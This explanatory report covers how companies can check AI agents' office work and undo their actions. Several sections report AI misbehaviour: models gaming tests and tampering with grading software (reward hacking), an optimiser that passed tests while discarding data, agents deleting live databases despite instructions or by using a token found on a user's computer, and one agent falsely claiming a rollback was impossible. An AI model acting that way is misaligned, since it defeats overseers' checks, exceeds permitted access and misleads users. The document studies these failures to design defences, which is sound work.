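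People testing an agent for bias lack the agreement that programmers have on what counts as a pass. The online shop's staff could settle their disagreement about free delivery by asking the marketing manager what the rule was supposed to be, but nobody can settle for everyone whether a loan agent should have equal error rates, equal approval rates or approvals that predict repayment equally well across groups. A bank can still write down which measure it has chosen, why, and how large a gap it will accept. It should do so before it sees the results, so that it isn't tempted to pick whichever measure makes its agent look fair.

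## Building checks that do the work of software tests

Once a bank writes down the largest gap between groups it will accept, a program can test the agent's results against that number. Most office work has no such test. *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatic checks for agents, reports that most tasks collected from real use come without one. An insurer or an accounts department therefore has to build its own, choosing from eight kinds.

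### One expense claim, eight checks

Suppose a saleswoman takes two clients to dinner. The bill is $186, and she sends her company a photo of the receipt and a short note. The company pays up to $60 per person for dinners with clients, so it owes her $180. An agent reads the receipt, enters the claim, decides the amount and pays it. The checks below are ordered from the one that catches the fewest kinds of error to the one that can catch the most.

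Format and range rules check each entry by itself. If the agent overlooks the decimal point in a $186.00 meal and enters $18,600, a rule that rejects any meal above $1,000 stops the claim. The same rule accepts the claim if the agent swaps two digits and enters $168.

Reconciliation compares the entry with a record that the agent didn't write. The company's expense software receives the saleswoman's card transactions directly from her bank. They show $186, so a program catches the swapped digits. It can also find that she already claimed this dinner last month. But it wouldn't catch a private birthday dinner claimed as a business expense, because the claim would match the card record.

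A company can write its policy as code that software applies automatically. If the agent proposes to pay $186, the program multiplies the limit of $60 per diner by three diners and lowers the payment to $180. But the program takes the number of diners from the agent's entry, so if the agent mistakenly counts four, the limit rises to $240 and the full $186 goes through.

A check of the final state examines the results of the agent's actions. Suppose the payment request times out, the agent sends it again, and both payments go through, but the agent reports only one. A separate program that checks the payment records for exactly one payment of $180 to the account on file would find two. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes such a program, which runs on its own schedule and reads the database and the ledger with its own tools, so it doesn't depend on the agent's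 report.

A machine-checked proof covers every possible case, not just the ones somebody tests. The company might want to prove that its policy program never pays more than $60 per person for one dinner. The proof fails at first because a diner can split a $300 bill into two receipts of $150, each below the limit for three people. After a programmer fixes this, the proof holds for every combination of receipts, though it still can't show that the dinner had anything to do with work.

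An expert scoring guide lists what an experienced auditor would look for, such as whether the guests belong to a current client and whether the note gives a business purpose. A good guide also separates serious faults from minor ones. *OfficeTown* (2026), a test of agents in simulated organizations, had 71 experts from eight fields review tasks and scoring criteria. Its severity levels for failures range from faults that make the work unusable to missing refinements that would be nice to have.

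An LLM judge can apply the guide to every claim. It might detect that one of the "clients" has the saleswoman's surname and that the dinner was on a Sunday. It might also accept an empty explanation because it is long and well written.

Finally, an auditor reads the claim and remembers that this client canceled its contract two months before the dinner, a detail nobody had thought to put in the guide.

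| Check | What it costs | Which fields have it | What can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range rules | A few hours to write, almost nothing to run | Nearly all work with electronic forms, including dose limits in pharmacies | A plausible wrong number |
| Reconciliation | Access to a record the agent can't change | Accounting, banking and stock control; often missing in medicine, where the patient's file may be the only record | An error in both records |
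| Policy as code | Time from experts and programmers, again after each change of policy | Tax, benefits, lending limits, insurance cover | A wrong fact fed into a correct rule |
| Final-state check | One program per type of task | Work that ends in a database entry, but not advice or argument | An acceptable result for a bad reason |
| Machine-checked proof | Specialists' time, even for short rules | Cryptography and some financial software; rare in offices | Anything the proven rule leaves out |
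| Expert scoring guide | Many hours of experts' time | Auditing, teaching, parts of medicine | A problem that no criterion covers |
| LLM judge | Often cents per case, plus regular comparison with experts | Any field with written work | A polished answer with a flaw |
| Expert reading | The most per case | Every profession, though experts are scarce | Whatever a hurried reader overlooks |

An expert can catch the most kinds of error, but a proof is the most certain check of the one rule it covers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, explains why no check is best in every respect. It compares checks by how easily they scale, how much of what people intend they capture, and how well they hold up when a model learns to exploit them. Tests scale and are fairly hard to fool, but they capture only a small part of what people intend. LLM judges scale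 and capture more of it but are easier to exploit. Experts capture it well and are hard to fool, but there aren't enough of them.

### Rules and proofs in tax and finance

Tax offices wrote policies as code long before language models existed. France's tax authority calculates income tax with rules written in a programming language designed for the purpose, and publishes the code. In 2021, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko presented Catala, a language for translating laws into programs. While translating the French rules on family benefits into Catala, they found an error in the government's official software. A benefits office could use an agent to collect the facts about a family and a program like this to calculate the benefit, just as a bank can use a scorecard to make its loan decisions.

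Proof is a stronger check, used in finance mainly for smart contracts, which are programs that move digital money automatically and are hard to correct once they run. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could write both a program and its proof. It translated 43 real software projects, some of them for smart contracts, into the proof language Lean, with 2,705 rules to prove. The best agent fully solved 27 of the 43 but proved none of the rules in the hardest projects.

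One of their examples is a rule that any new account in a bank's ledger must start with a balance of zero. A proof of this rule covers every possible ledger and account number, which is more than anyone could test. But the rule alone would also accept a program that empties every other account when it opens a new one. Human reviewers also missed errors in some of the project's rules. Ye and colleagues found these errors by letting agents prove that a rule was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program broke it.

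Checks therefore need tests of their own. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which evaluates agents in a simulated company, runs each task's checks on a correct example and on deliberately faulty versions. The correct example must pass every check, and the faulty ones must fail the checks written for them. Even after this, a quality-control team rated the checks fair in only 501 of 562 ratings, and the researchers reworded the checks behind the other 61.

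An agent can write the checks, but it may make different mistakes than a person would. On one programming benchmark, *Veritas* found that AI-written checks mainly rejected correct work, while the official checks more often accepted wrong work. If an accounts department's checks wrongly reject expense claims, employees will complain, but the department needs to plant errors to find out whether the checks are too lenient.

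### Two gaps between a check and reality

Even a proof can approve something nobody wants. Krentsel and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, explain this with what they call the two-gap framework. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what the written requirements state. The model gap is the difference between the real world and the conditions that the check assumes. ("Model" here means a description of the surroundings, not a language model.)

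Their main example is a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. An AI system was told to speed one up, and its version ran about six times as fast and passed every correctness test. But the test data could all be generated from one number, so the new program kept only that number and recalculated each value whenever a test looked it up. It would have lost real data, such as a customer's address, that can't be generated this way.

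The requirement gap was that the written requirements didn't state that a store must keep the values it receives. The model gap was that the test data were predictable, unlike real data. More realistic data would have narrowed the model gap, but the requirement would still have been missing, and the researchers admit they hadn't thought to write it down either.

The same two gaps occur in medicine. Suppose that, under a simplified guideline, doctors raise the dose of a blood pressure medicine if the upper reading is still above 130 after three months. A clinic's agent finds a reading of 148 in the record of an 84-year-old woman and proposes a higher dose. A program that checks the proposal against the guideline accepts it.

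The woman has fallen twice after standing up too fast, and she cares more about avoiding another fall than about slightly lowering her risk of a stroke. The guideline doesn't account for this preference, which is a requirement gap. It also assumes that patients take their medicine, but she stopped two months ago because it made her dizzy. This model gap could become dangerous if she goes into hospital, where nurses give her the full new dose and her blood pressure drops. Pharmacy records might show that she had stopped collecting her tablets, but only a conversation with her would reveal what she wants.

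Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally prove that either gap is closed while people's wishes and the world keep changing. They make an exception for narrow tasks. Engineers can prove that an electronic circuit adds two small numbers correctly for every input, but the proof doesn't cover how hot the circuit gets. Some office tasks, such as adding up the lines of an invoice, come close to this, but choosing a treatment does not.

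For other work, they recommend using the results to revise the requirements and the checks as well as the faulty output. People often find it easier to judge a concrete case than to state a general rule. For example, a company may realize that it wants a person to approve large refunds only after its agent makes one above $1,000. An agent that has handled thousands of refunds under $100 should therefore ask for approval before making its first one above $1,000.

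### Tests miss errors in software too

Programmers' tests are useful but far from complete. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of a popular programming benchmark in which 7.8% of the code changes accepted as correct failed the developers' own tests.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured what happens when such errors accumulate. They built 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 open-source projects. An agent received each request in a fresh conversation and started from the code as it had left it after the previous request. Hidden tests graded every step, but the agent never saw the results.

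Ten agents completed an average of 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of chains of 20 requests. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 66.7% of the chains. If each request has a 95% chance of success and errors are independent, an agent should complete 20 requests without a mistake about 36% of the time. The agents completed 39% of the chains without a mistake. In the other chains they completed, they made mistakes but had repaired them by the end.

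The agents usually declared a request finished when their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. After an uncaught mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. The insurer's false $25,000 limit spread in the same way. Agents did almost as well on verified agent-written code as on human-written code.

Cuadron and Gupta then added a check that, after each failed request, told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work. The share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%. In tests with two models, naming the failed test once helped about as much as three rounds of rejections without details. An expense program should therefore report that the limit for three diners is $180, not just that it has rejected the claim.

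The study covers only Python code, and language models wrote the requests. Its hidden tests also can't measure whether a user would have liked the result, so the true failure rate may be higher.

### Passing the check without doing the work

A helpful rejection message is risky because it also shows the agent how to pass. An agent whose job is to get claims approved can follow the policy and pay $180, or change the number of diners from three to four. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system meets a measured goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. The system doesn't have to intend to deceive. If it tries many solutions and keeps whatever scores best, it will eventually find such shortcuts.

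Agents do cheat on checks in practice. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the evaluator METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. The Qwen team found that one of its own models, during training, fitted its code too closely to the visible tests in 30% of runs and tampered with the grading software in 8.25%. These runs passed less often than average, perhaps because the team had already closed the easiest loopholes or because agents resort to tricks when they are stuck. The model found a ready-made solution in only 4.32% of runs, but 72% of those runs passed, compared with 60% overall.

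The team then added a judge that filtered out badly designed tasks and a monitor that tracked how the agent reached its result. On three versions of a programming benchmark, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved without cheating rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Better checks can therefore suppress known ways of cheating. But *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed check will keep working as models improve, because a stronger model finds weaknesses that a weaker one missed.

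An accounts department can make its checks harder to game by taking important facts from sources the agent can't edit. The saleswoman could enter her guests' names in a separate form, and the policy program could count the names on that form. Krentsel and colleagues also recommend holding back some evidence for the final check, so that the agent can't tailor its work to that evidence.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

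The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human graders of its freelance test, the Remote Labor Index. The automatic grader was itself an agent, and it opened the files in professional software and compared them with a freelancer's work. The center set its strictness so that it matched human verdicts on four older models, then used it on two new ones. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results:

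| Model | Human graders accepted | LLM judge accepted | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models together | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge still ranked the models in almost the correct order, but it was poor at predicting whether a client would accept the work, partly because checking a project takes the same skills as doing it. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to produce a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom from a 3D model. It made the picture with an image generator instead, and its 3D model was crude. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice.

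Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found a similar problem when companies use a judge to decide whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. Li had three LLM judges assess the work of 35 coding agents on 250 tasks, where tests showed which attempts had succeeded. The more capable the agent, the more often the judges accepted its failed attempts, perhaps because a strong agent's mistakes look more convincing.

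A company might hope to correct for this by measuring the judge's errors once. If the judge accepts a share t of correct work and a share f of wrong work, the true success rate is

(share accepted − f) ÷ (t − f).

Suppose the old agent is right 70% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct work (t) and 20% of its wrong work (f). The judge then accepts 69% of its work overall, and the formula correctly gives 70%. The new agent is also right 70% of the time, but its errors are more plausible, so f rises to 30%. The judge accepts 72% of its work, which makes the new agent look 3 points better. With the old error rates, the formula gives 74.3%, which widens the false gain to 4.3 points. In Li's data, correcting with the old version's error rates raised the average error in such comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

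LLM judges also tend to favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked it. All eight models showed this bias, and for GPT-5.6 Sol the difference was almost three places. Neither removing the scoring guide nor revealing which model wrote each answer made much difference. Doctors haven't finished rating the answers, so it isn't clear which judges come closest to expert opinion. A hospital comparing several models should at least avoid using one of them as the only judge.

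Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human answers to each question as the standard. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is about

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the average correlation between their errors. For the nine models r was 0.391, so they were worth 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would never exceed 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in about 9% of cases.

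Kohli tested mostly models from 2025 or earlier, and tested them on sentence logic, so the results may not apply to newer models or to expense auditing. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that the 2026 judges it tested had almost stopped preferring answers because of their position in the list, although all five still showed a bias related to length. Shared errors may be harder to remove. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more errors in common, so better judges could also be less independent of each other. A bank statement or a laboratory result is a more useful second check because it doesn't come from a language model.

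### Checking a diagnosis against medical guidelines

An LLM judge may do better if it compares an agent's work with a professional standard instead of relying on its own impression. In *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026) tried this with agents that diagnose patients from hospital records. The agent reads the patient's history, requests examinations and tests, and makes a diagnosis. A program then finds the guidelines for that diagnosis, and a judge model assesses whether each of the agent's steps agrees with them.

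The judge's answer is a number s between 0 and 1, namely the probability it gives to "yes" as a share of "yes" and "no" together. The simplest version of the method adds up the evidence from all the steps:

S = sum of log(s ÷ (1 − s)).

Suppose the judge rates a patient's history 0.8, a physical examination 0.4 and a scan 0.9. The history and scan raise S, while the examination lowers it because its rating is below 0.5. Taken literally, the three ratings would mean a 96% chance that the diagnosis is right. But a judge's ratings are often overconfident, so the researchers estimate the actual probability for each value of S from cases with known diagnoses. The full method also uses several guidelines at once and gives less weight to early steps. If the result is uncertain, it looks up more guidelines and compares the diagnosis with the closest alternatives.

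The researchers tested the method on three diseases in MIMIC-IV, a large database of American hospital records. On the scales of the Princeton tests, it scored above 0.94 for distinguishing errors from correct results and had a Brier score above 0.90. When the method chose the best of several attempts by the agent, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 77.5%. Clinicians who tried it also found it useful.

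Without the guidelines, the same kind of judge gave ratings that didn't reliably separate right from wrong reasoning. This suggests that insurers and tax offices, which also have detailed written standards, could improve their LLM judges in a similar way.

The method is still far from ready for clinical use. More than one in five diagnoses were still wrong, and a method that works for three diseases in old records may do worse with a patient who has several illnesses or a rare one. It also has the same gaps as the guidelines, so an agent that follows every step of the blood pressure guideline may get a high score for its proposal for the 84-year-old woman.

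### Critics and gatekeepers

The evidence on AI reviewers seems contradictory. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, ten models reviewed finished code and were right 53% of the time, close to chance. Some accepted nearly all the wrong code, while others rejected about half of the correct code. But the Center for AI Safety found that its agents did better freelance work when a second agent acted as a demanding client, opened the files and asked for changes. The agents that did the work tended to be too optimistic about it.

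*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) also found that a separate critic is worth its cost. On one programming benchmark, agents with one critic and one round of review reached 62.7% accuracy, and a second round raised this to 65.6%. The critic and the resulting revisions added at most 25% to the total cost. Asking the main agent to recheck its own work brought less improvement for the money. In two examples, the critic tested a case that the agent had overlooked and gave the agent a failure it could reproduce.

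The two results are consistent because a critic's mistakes are easier to correct than a gatekeeper's. A gatekeeper decides whether the work is good enough, so if it wrongly accepts a claim, the money goes out. A critic only points out something to check, and if it is wrong, the agent can look again and leave its work alone. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct code at random, the code still worked after about 98% of the unnecessary repairs, and rejecting one correct result in ten lowered the share of completed projects by no more than 2 percentage points.

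False alarms may do more harm when no test can confirm that the original answer was right. In *Vestrum* (2026), one reviewing agent rewrote 82 of 120 finished answers to questions about long records, correcting 5 wrong answers but making 9 right ones wrong. Checking each note against its source as the agent wrote it worked much better, correcting 17 of the 18 notes examined during development. This is another reason for the insurer to check a policy limit when the agent enters it.

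A good critic is also useless if nobody acts on its comments. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) studied teams of agents solving mathematics problems. When the first answer was wrong, a team with a specialized reviewer repaired it in 11.0% of cases and ignored the problem in 48.8%. The software around an agent should therefore require the agent to respond to every objection, and pass the claim to a person if the agent and the critic still disagree.

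### Putting the cheap checks first

Krentsel and colleagues recommend running checks in order of increasing cost and realism, so that the cheap ones remove most bad work before the expensive ones begin. Suppose the expense department handles 10,000 claims a month, the agent gets 500 of them wrong, and an auditor costs $20 per claim. Having the auditor review every claim would cost $200,000 a month.

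Range rules, reconciliation and the policy program might catch 300 of the wrong claims at almost no cost. An LLM judge then reads the other 9,700 claims and flags 600, including 120 of the 200 that are still wrong. The auditor reads those 600 for $12,000. That leaves 80 wrong claims among the 9,100 unflagged ones.

If the auditor also reads 300 randomly chosen unflagged claims, for another $6,000, two or three should turn out to be wrong. The estimate will be rough after one month but will improve as the sample grows. The department can also look for what the wrong claims have in common and write a new rule based on it. It should start a new sample whenever the agent or the judge changes, because Li's results show that the old error rates may no longer apply.

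Connecting the system to the company's list of current clients would probably catch more of the remaining 80 wrong claims than a second LLM judge would, including the dinner with the client that had canceled its contract. If the second judge also caught 60% of wrong claims and its errors were independent of the first judge's, it would find 48 of the 80. But if the first judge missed a claim because the explanation was long and well written, the second may well miss it for the same reason.

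## Making an agent's actions reversible

The expense department's checks still miss about 80 wrong claims a month, so the company also needs ways to undo its agent's actions. If the agent overpaid the saleswoman, the company can deduct the difference from her next salary, but it cannot undo the disclosure if the agent mistakenly sent her medical certificate to a client.

### What an office has instead of version control

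Version control gives programmers a full history, a visible difference between versions, a separate branch (a parallel copy that affects nobody else until someone merges it) and a return to any earlier state. Other systems usually offer only parts of this:

| | Full history | Visible difference | Separate branch | Return to an earlier state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient record | Usually, in a log of changes | Often only in that log, which doctors rarely open | Unsigned notes and orders | A correction beside the original entry, but any treatment has already happened |
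| Ledger | Yes, because accountants correct an entry by adding another | Each entry is itself the change | Entries that nobody has posted yet | A reversing entry corrects the books but doesn't bring the money back |
| Contract | If someone keeps the drafts | Tracked changes | Any draft before signature | Freely before signature, afterwards usually only if the other side agrees |
| E-mail | Copies in the sent folder | None | The drafts folder | None after the first seconds or minutes |

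Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever made the change must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider must have seen the change or acted on it. Code on a branch usually meets all three. A hospital's change log may meet only the first. If an agent deletes a penicillin allergy from a patient's record, a nurse can restore the entry from the log in a minute, but a doctor may have prescribed penicillin in the meantime.

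### Erase, compensate or neither

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes and suggest a default rule for each. The examples in the table are invented.

| Class | Example | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Looking up a price | Act alone |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| Compensable, at a known and limited cost | Booking a hotel room with a cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
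| Hard to recover, because it needs a person or an outside process | Locking an employee out of an account | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Sending a diagnosis to the wrong person | Never act alone |

A drug that a patient has swallowed also belongs in the last class, because an antidote may limit the harm from some drugs but can't undo the dose.

An action's class can depend on the circumstances. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple form, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. The order of actions matters too, because an outgoing message is more dangerous once the agent has read private data. Their software therefore treats any outgoing call after that point as irreversible, unless the recipient is on an approved list.

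They also labeled 536 tools that agents use for files, databases, payments and other services. Of the 203 that change something, they classed 115 as irreversible. This is compatible with the 0.8% of calls that looked irreversible in Anthropic's sample, since an agent may rarely use such a tool. The labels are only drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools with an AI's help, only about half of the resulting ratings matched them. Most of the others were stricter. The draft listed 31 of these tools as restorable, while the review listed only two. A bank that adopts such a list should test every tool its agent will use to confirm that actions listed as reversible can be undone.

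### Two deleted databases

Software firms have good tools for undoing mistakes, but an agent can still bypass them. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent that Replit sells for building and running apps. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a report filed in the AI Incident Database, but the agent deleted his live database.

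The agent was supposed to be working on a development version, but nothing separated that version from the live data. It told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he later found that "the rollback did work", as he wrote in posts quoted by LatestLY. Documentation quoted by The Stack lists database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit afterwards began separating development and live databases automatically and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. An agent can hallucinate that damage is permanent, so a firm should write down its recovery procedure in advance and have a person try it.

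A better-documented case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies and kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's computer. It used the token to delete the live database and its backups with a single call, causing a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

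Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains why the usual protection failed. Railway gave people who deleted a database on its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but its servers deleted the data at once when a program sent them the same command directly. The company knew about this difference, which an employee had explained to another customer who lost data on April 13 (Railway, *Postgress volume lost*, 2026). The token also gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway offers tokens limited to one project.

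PocketOS first heard that its data was unrecoverable, but Railway had restored it by April 27, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway now delays every deletion, including of backups, by 48 hours.

People outside software have had similar accidents. In November 2026 the law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He got them back because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them (Cross 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*). A television production reportedly lost months of editing when an agent with access to its server wiped a finished season weeks before release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

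### Substitutes for a branch and a rollback

A draft is the simplest substitute for a branch. The agent prepares the letter, payment or order, and nothing happens until someone releases it. Railway lets customers collect changes this way and see the differences before any take effect. A draft works best if it shows what could be wrong. A payment draft, for example, should show the recipient's old and new bank details side by side.

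A trial run goes further and shows what an action would do. Some services offer a "dry run", which reports the expected result of a command without carrying it out. An accounts department can also let its agent close the month in a copy of the ledger, and adopt the result only if the totals are right. The copy must be separate from the original, and telling the agent to change only the copy doesn't ensure that it is. In September 2026 Claude Code deleted about 48,000 real files in 103 seconds although its user had told it to change only a test copy. Cross traces the mistake to a Windows link that makes one folder appear inside another.

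A snapshot is a stored copy of the whole system at one moment. Restoring it removes the agent's mistake, but also everything other people have done since. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring the saved version of a file erased a colleague's later edits every time. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's change when the colleague had edited another paragraph. When both had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. A hospital that restored last night's records would lose this morning's admissions, so it needs to reverse individual entries instead.

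Delaying an action gives people time to notice a mistake, but only if somebody checks. When a customer deletes a database on Railway's website, the company sends an e-mail with a link to restore it. A payroll department could similarly hold changed bank details for two days and notify the employee at the old address.

Limits on access and amounts cap the loss from a mistake, though they don't undo it. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, call this damage confinement. An assistant that may read e-mail but not send it can't send a confidential file to the wrong person. The limit has to be set in the permissions, because an agent can ignore instructions, as Lemkin's did. Payments also need a limit on the total. With only the accounts department's limit of $200 per payment, an agent that repeats a mistake 100 times can still lose $20,000. A daily cap of $1,000 would stop it after five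 $200 payments.

When an action has already reached the outside world, the remaining option is a compensating action, such as a refund, a cancellation or a correction. This offsets the first action but does not erase it, and some of its effects usually remain.

### Moving one patient's operation

Suppose a hospital's agent moves a man's hip replacement from June 23 to a free slot on June 9. He takes a blood thinner that he must stop five days before surgery.

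| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read his file and the calendar | None needed | Nothing |
| 2. Reserve the operating room for June 9 | Release it | Another patient could have used the slot |
| 3. Have the implant delivered earlier | Change the date back | A fee |
| 4. Book his transport | Cancel it | A fee |
| 5. Give up the slot on June 23 | Book it again, if it is still free | A much later date |
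| 6. Tell him the new date and to stop the blood thinner on June 4 | Call him with a correction | Canceled plans, or a message he never hears |
| 7. He stops taking it | None for the missed doses | A higher risk of a blood clot |
| 8. The operation | None | The operation |

If the transport company has no car on June 9, the agent has completed only the first three steps. It can change the implant delivery back and then release the operating room. It should work backwards because later bookings depend on earlier ones. If it released the room first and then crashed, the implant would still arrive, but no operating room would be booked.

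The order of the original steps matters just as much. An agent that gave up June 23 before reserving June 9 could leave the patient with no date. After step 5, the agent can restore the old date only if no one else has taken the slot, so the hospital should keep both slots until the surgeon, the anesthetist and the ward have confirmed. It should also send the message last. From June 4, the change can't be fully undone, because a doctor can restart the drug but can't make up for the days the patient has gone without it.

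If the booking system's reply gets lost, the agent may try again and reserve a second room, just as the expense agent paid for one dinner twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that such a retry duplicates an action instead of correcting it. Long before agents existed, engineers solved this by giving each request a unique number, so that the receiving system carries it out only once. Cancellations and refunds need these numbers too, or the agent may refund the same fee twice.

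### Agents with a built-in undo

In 1987, database researchers described this method, which they called a "saga", as splitting a long task into small steps, each with an action that compensates for it. Patil and colleagues at Berkeley were among the first to apply a similar idea to language models. They argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to approve a proposed command, so an agent could act first if its user could undo the result.

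GoEX, a program by Patil and colleagues, distinguishes actions that can be undone from those that can't, and limits the agent's access for actions that can't. For a database, it can keep a change provisional until the user confirms it, which guarantees that the change can be undone but may make other users wait. Alternatively, a language model can write a command that reverses the change, which GoEX first tests on a small mock database. This second method assumes that the test data resembles the real data. Patil and colleagues published the design without measured results, and accepted that the model might get a new undo command wrong once before the program learned from the failure.

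*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a project by the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM, built undo into agents that repair failures in cloud computing. It separates commands that only read from those that change something, and allows a change only if it can be undone. It blocks destructive commands or makes them recoverable, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

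Before each repair, the system records the current state and its severity:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × failed machines

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ express how serious each problem is. If severity is no higher after the repair, the change stays. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses the commands in order, starting with the last, and another attempt begins. In one example, a faulty repair raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

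The researchers tested three versions with GPT-4o on 13 cloud failures:

| Version | Failures repaired | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | about 1 minute | $0.16 |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | about 20 minutes | $0.93 |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | about 14 minutes | $0.88 |

Retrying alone helped little because each failed repair left the system harder to fix. The sample is small and GPT-4o is an old model, but the differences are large. The design assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that each attempt has at most 20 commands, and that undo restores the earlier state exactly, which Chen and colleagues admit is still difficult in practice.

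A hospital couldn't use this method on its live calendar. If the agent moved the hip operation six times until the schedule improved, the patient would receive six contradictory messages. The agent could instead try all six plans on a copy of the calendar and publish only the best.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes using ordinary software to undo an agent's actions. The software logs every tool call and pairs tools with ones that reverse them, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". After a failure, it retries, then looks for an alternative, and finally compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. The software correctly canceled the first two bookings in two of three runs, while an agent without it failed every time.

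The system failed all three runs with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, and Perera and colleagues suspect that hallucinations were the cause. A language model still had to work out which tool cancels which in these tests, so it would be safer for a firm to enter the pairs itself. The system also treats any tool without a known compensating action as having no lasting effects. This default is wrong for a hospital, where the steps that have no compensating action are often the most serious.

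An agent can also take too many compensating actions. In the same study, a planning system called SagaLLM had to schedule jobs on machines that had permanently failed. With no limit on its attempts, it carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions. If these had involved hotel bookings, each could have cost a fee, so the number of compensating actions needs a cap too.

Other work from 2026 tries to plan how to undo an action before the agent takes it, or to limit how much must be undone. *POLAR* (2026) looks for a sequence of tool calls that would restore the earlier state, and Waghmare and Sufi report that it blocks an action if recovery looks too unlikely. *DART* (2026) reverses one failed step while keeping later work that is still valid. Saved checkpoints alone don't show which rollbacks are safe, so this also needs a rule for that. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes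 marking everything an agent does for one task with the same number, across every system it uses. Software could then restore earlier versions where they exist and take compensating actions where they don't, without reversing another agent's work.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own context from the outside world. Software can always delete the last part of the context, but this doesn't recall an e-mail the agent has already sent. The agent may even send it again, because it no longer has any record of the first one. The log of completed actions should therefore survive a rollback.

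*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, calls rollback the rarest capability, and reversing outside effects such as payments rarer still. It recommends recording which information each action relied on. When someone opened the policy, such a record would have let the insurer list every repair approved under the false $25,000 limit. Zhu and Cai add that researchers often evaluate recovery in settings they can reset, unlike a live bank or hospital.

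### Harm before the reversal, and the cost of waiting

A reversible decision can cause permanent harm before it is reversed. Suppose an agent wrongly stops a family's housing benefit, and the office restores it with full back pay three weeks later. By then the family has missed its rent and borrowed at high interest, and the landlord has started eviction proceedings. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat an action's severity separately from its reversibility.

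For such decisions, the time until someone notices the error matters more than the time needed to correct it. The family will notice when the money doesn't arrive, but a rejected job applicant may never learn of a mistake, even if the employer could reverse it with one click. Zhu and Cai argue that affected people need their own ways to receive notice, contest a decision and get a remedy. The benefits office could give two weeks' notice before stopping payments, which would cost it two weeks of benefits when the agent was right.

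Like any other check, delaying an action is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

Suppose 2% of a clinic's appointment messages are wrong, a clerk catches half of these during a one-hour hold, and each wrong message costs $150. The hold saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $150, or $1.50 per message. If the clerk's check costs 50 cents per message and the delay doesn't affect the patient, the clinic should keep the hold.

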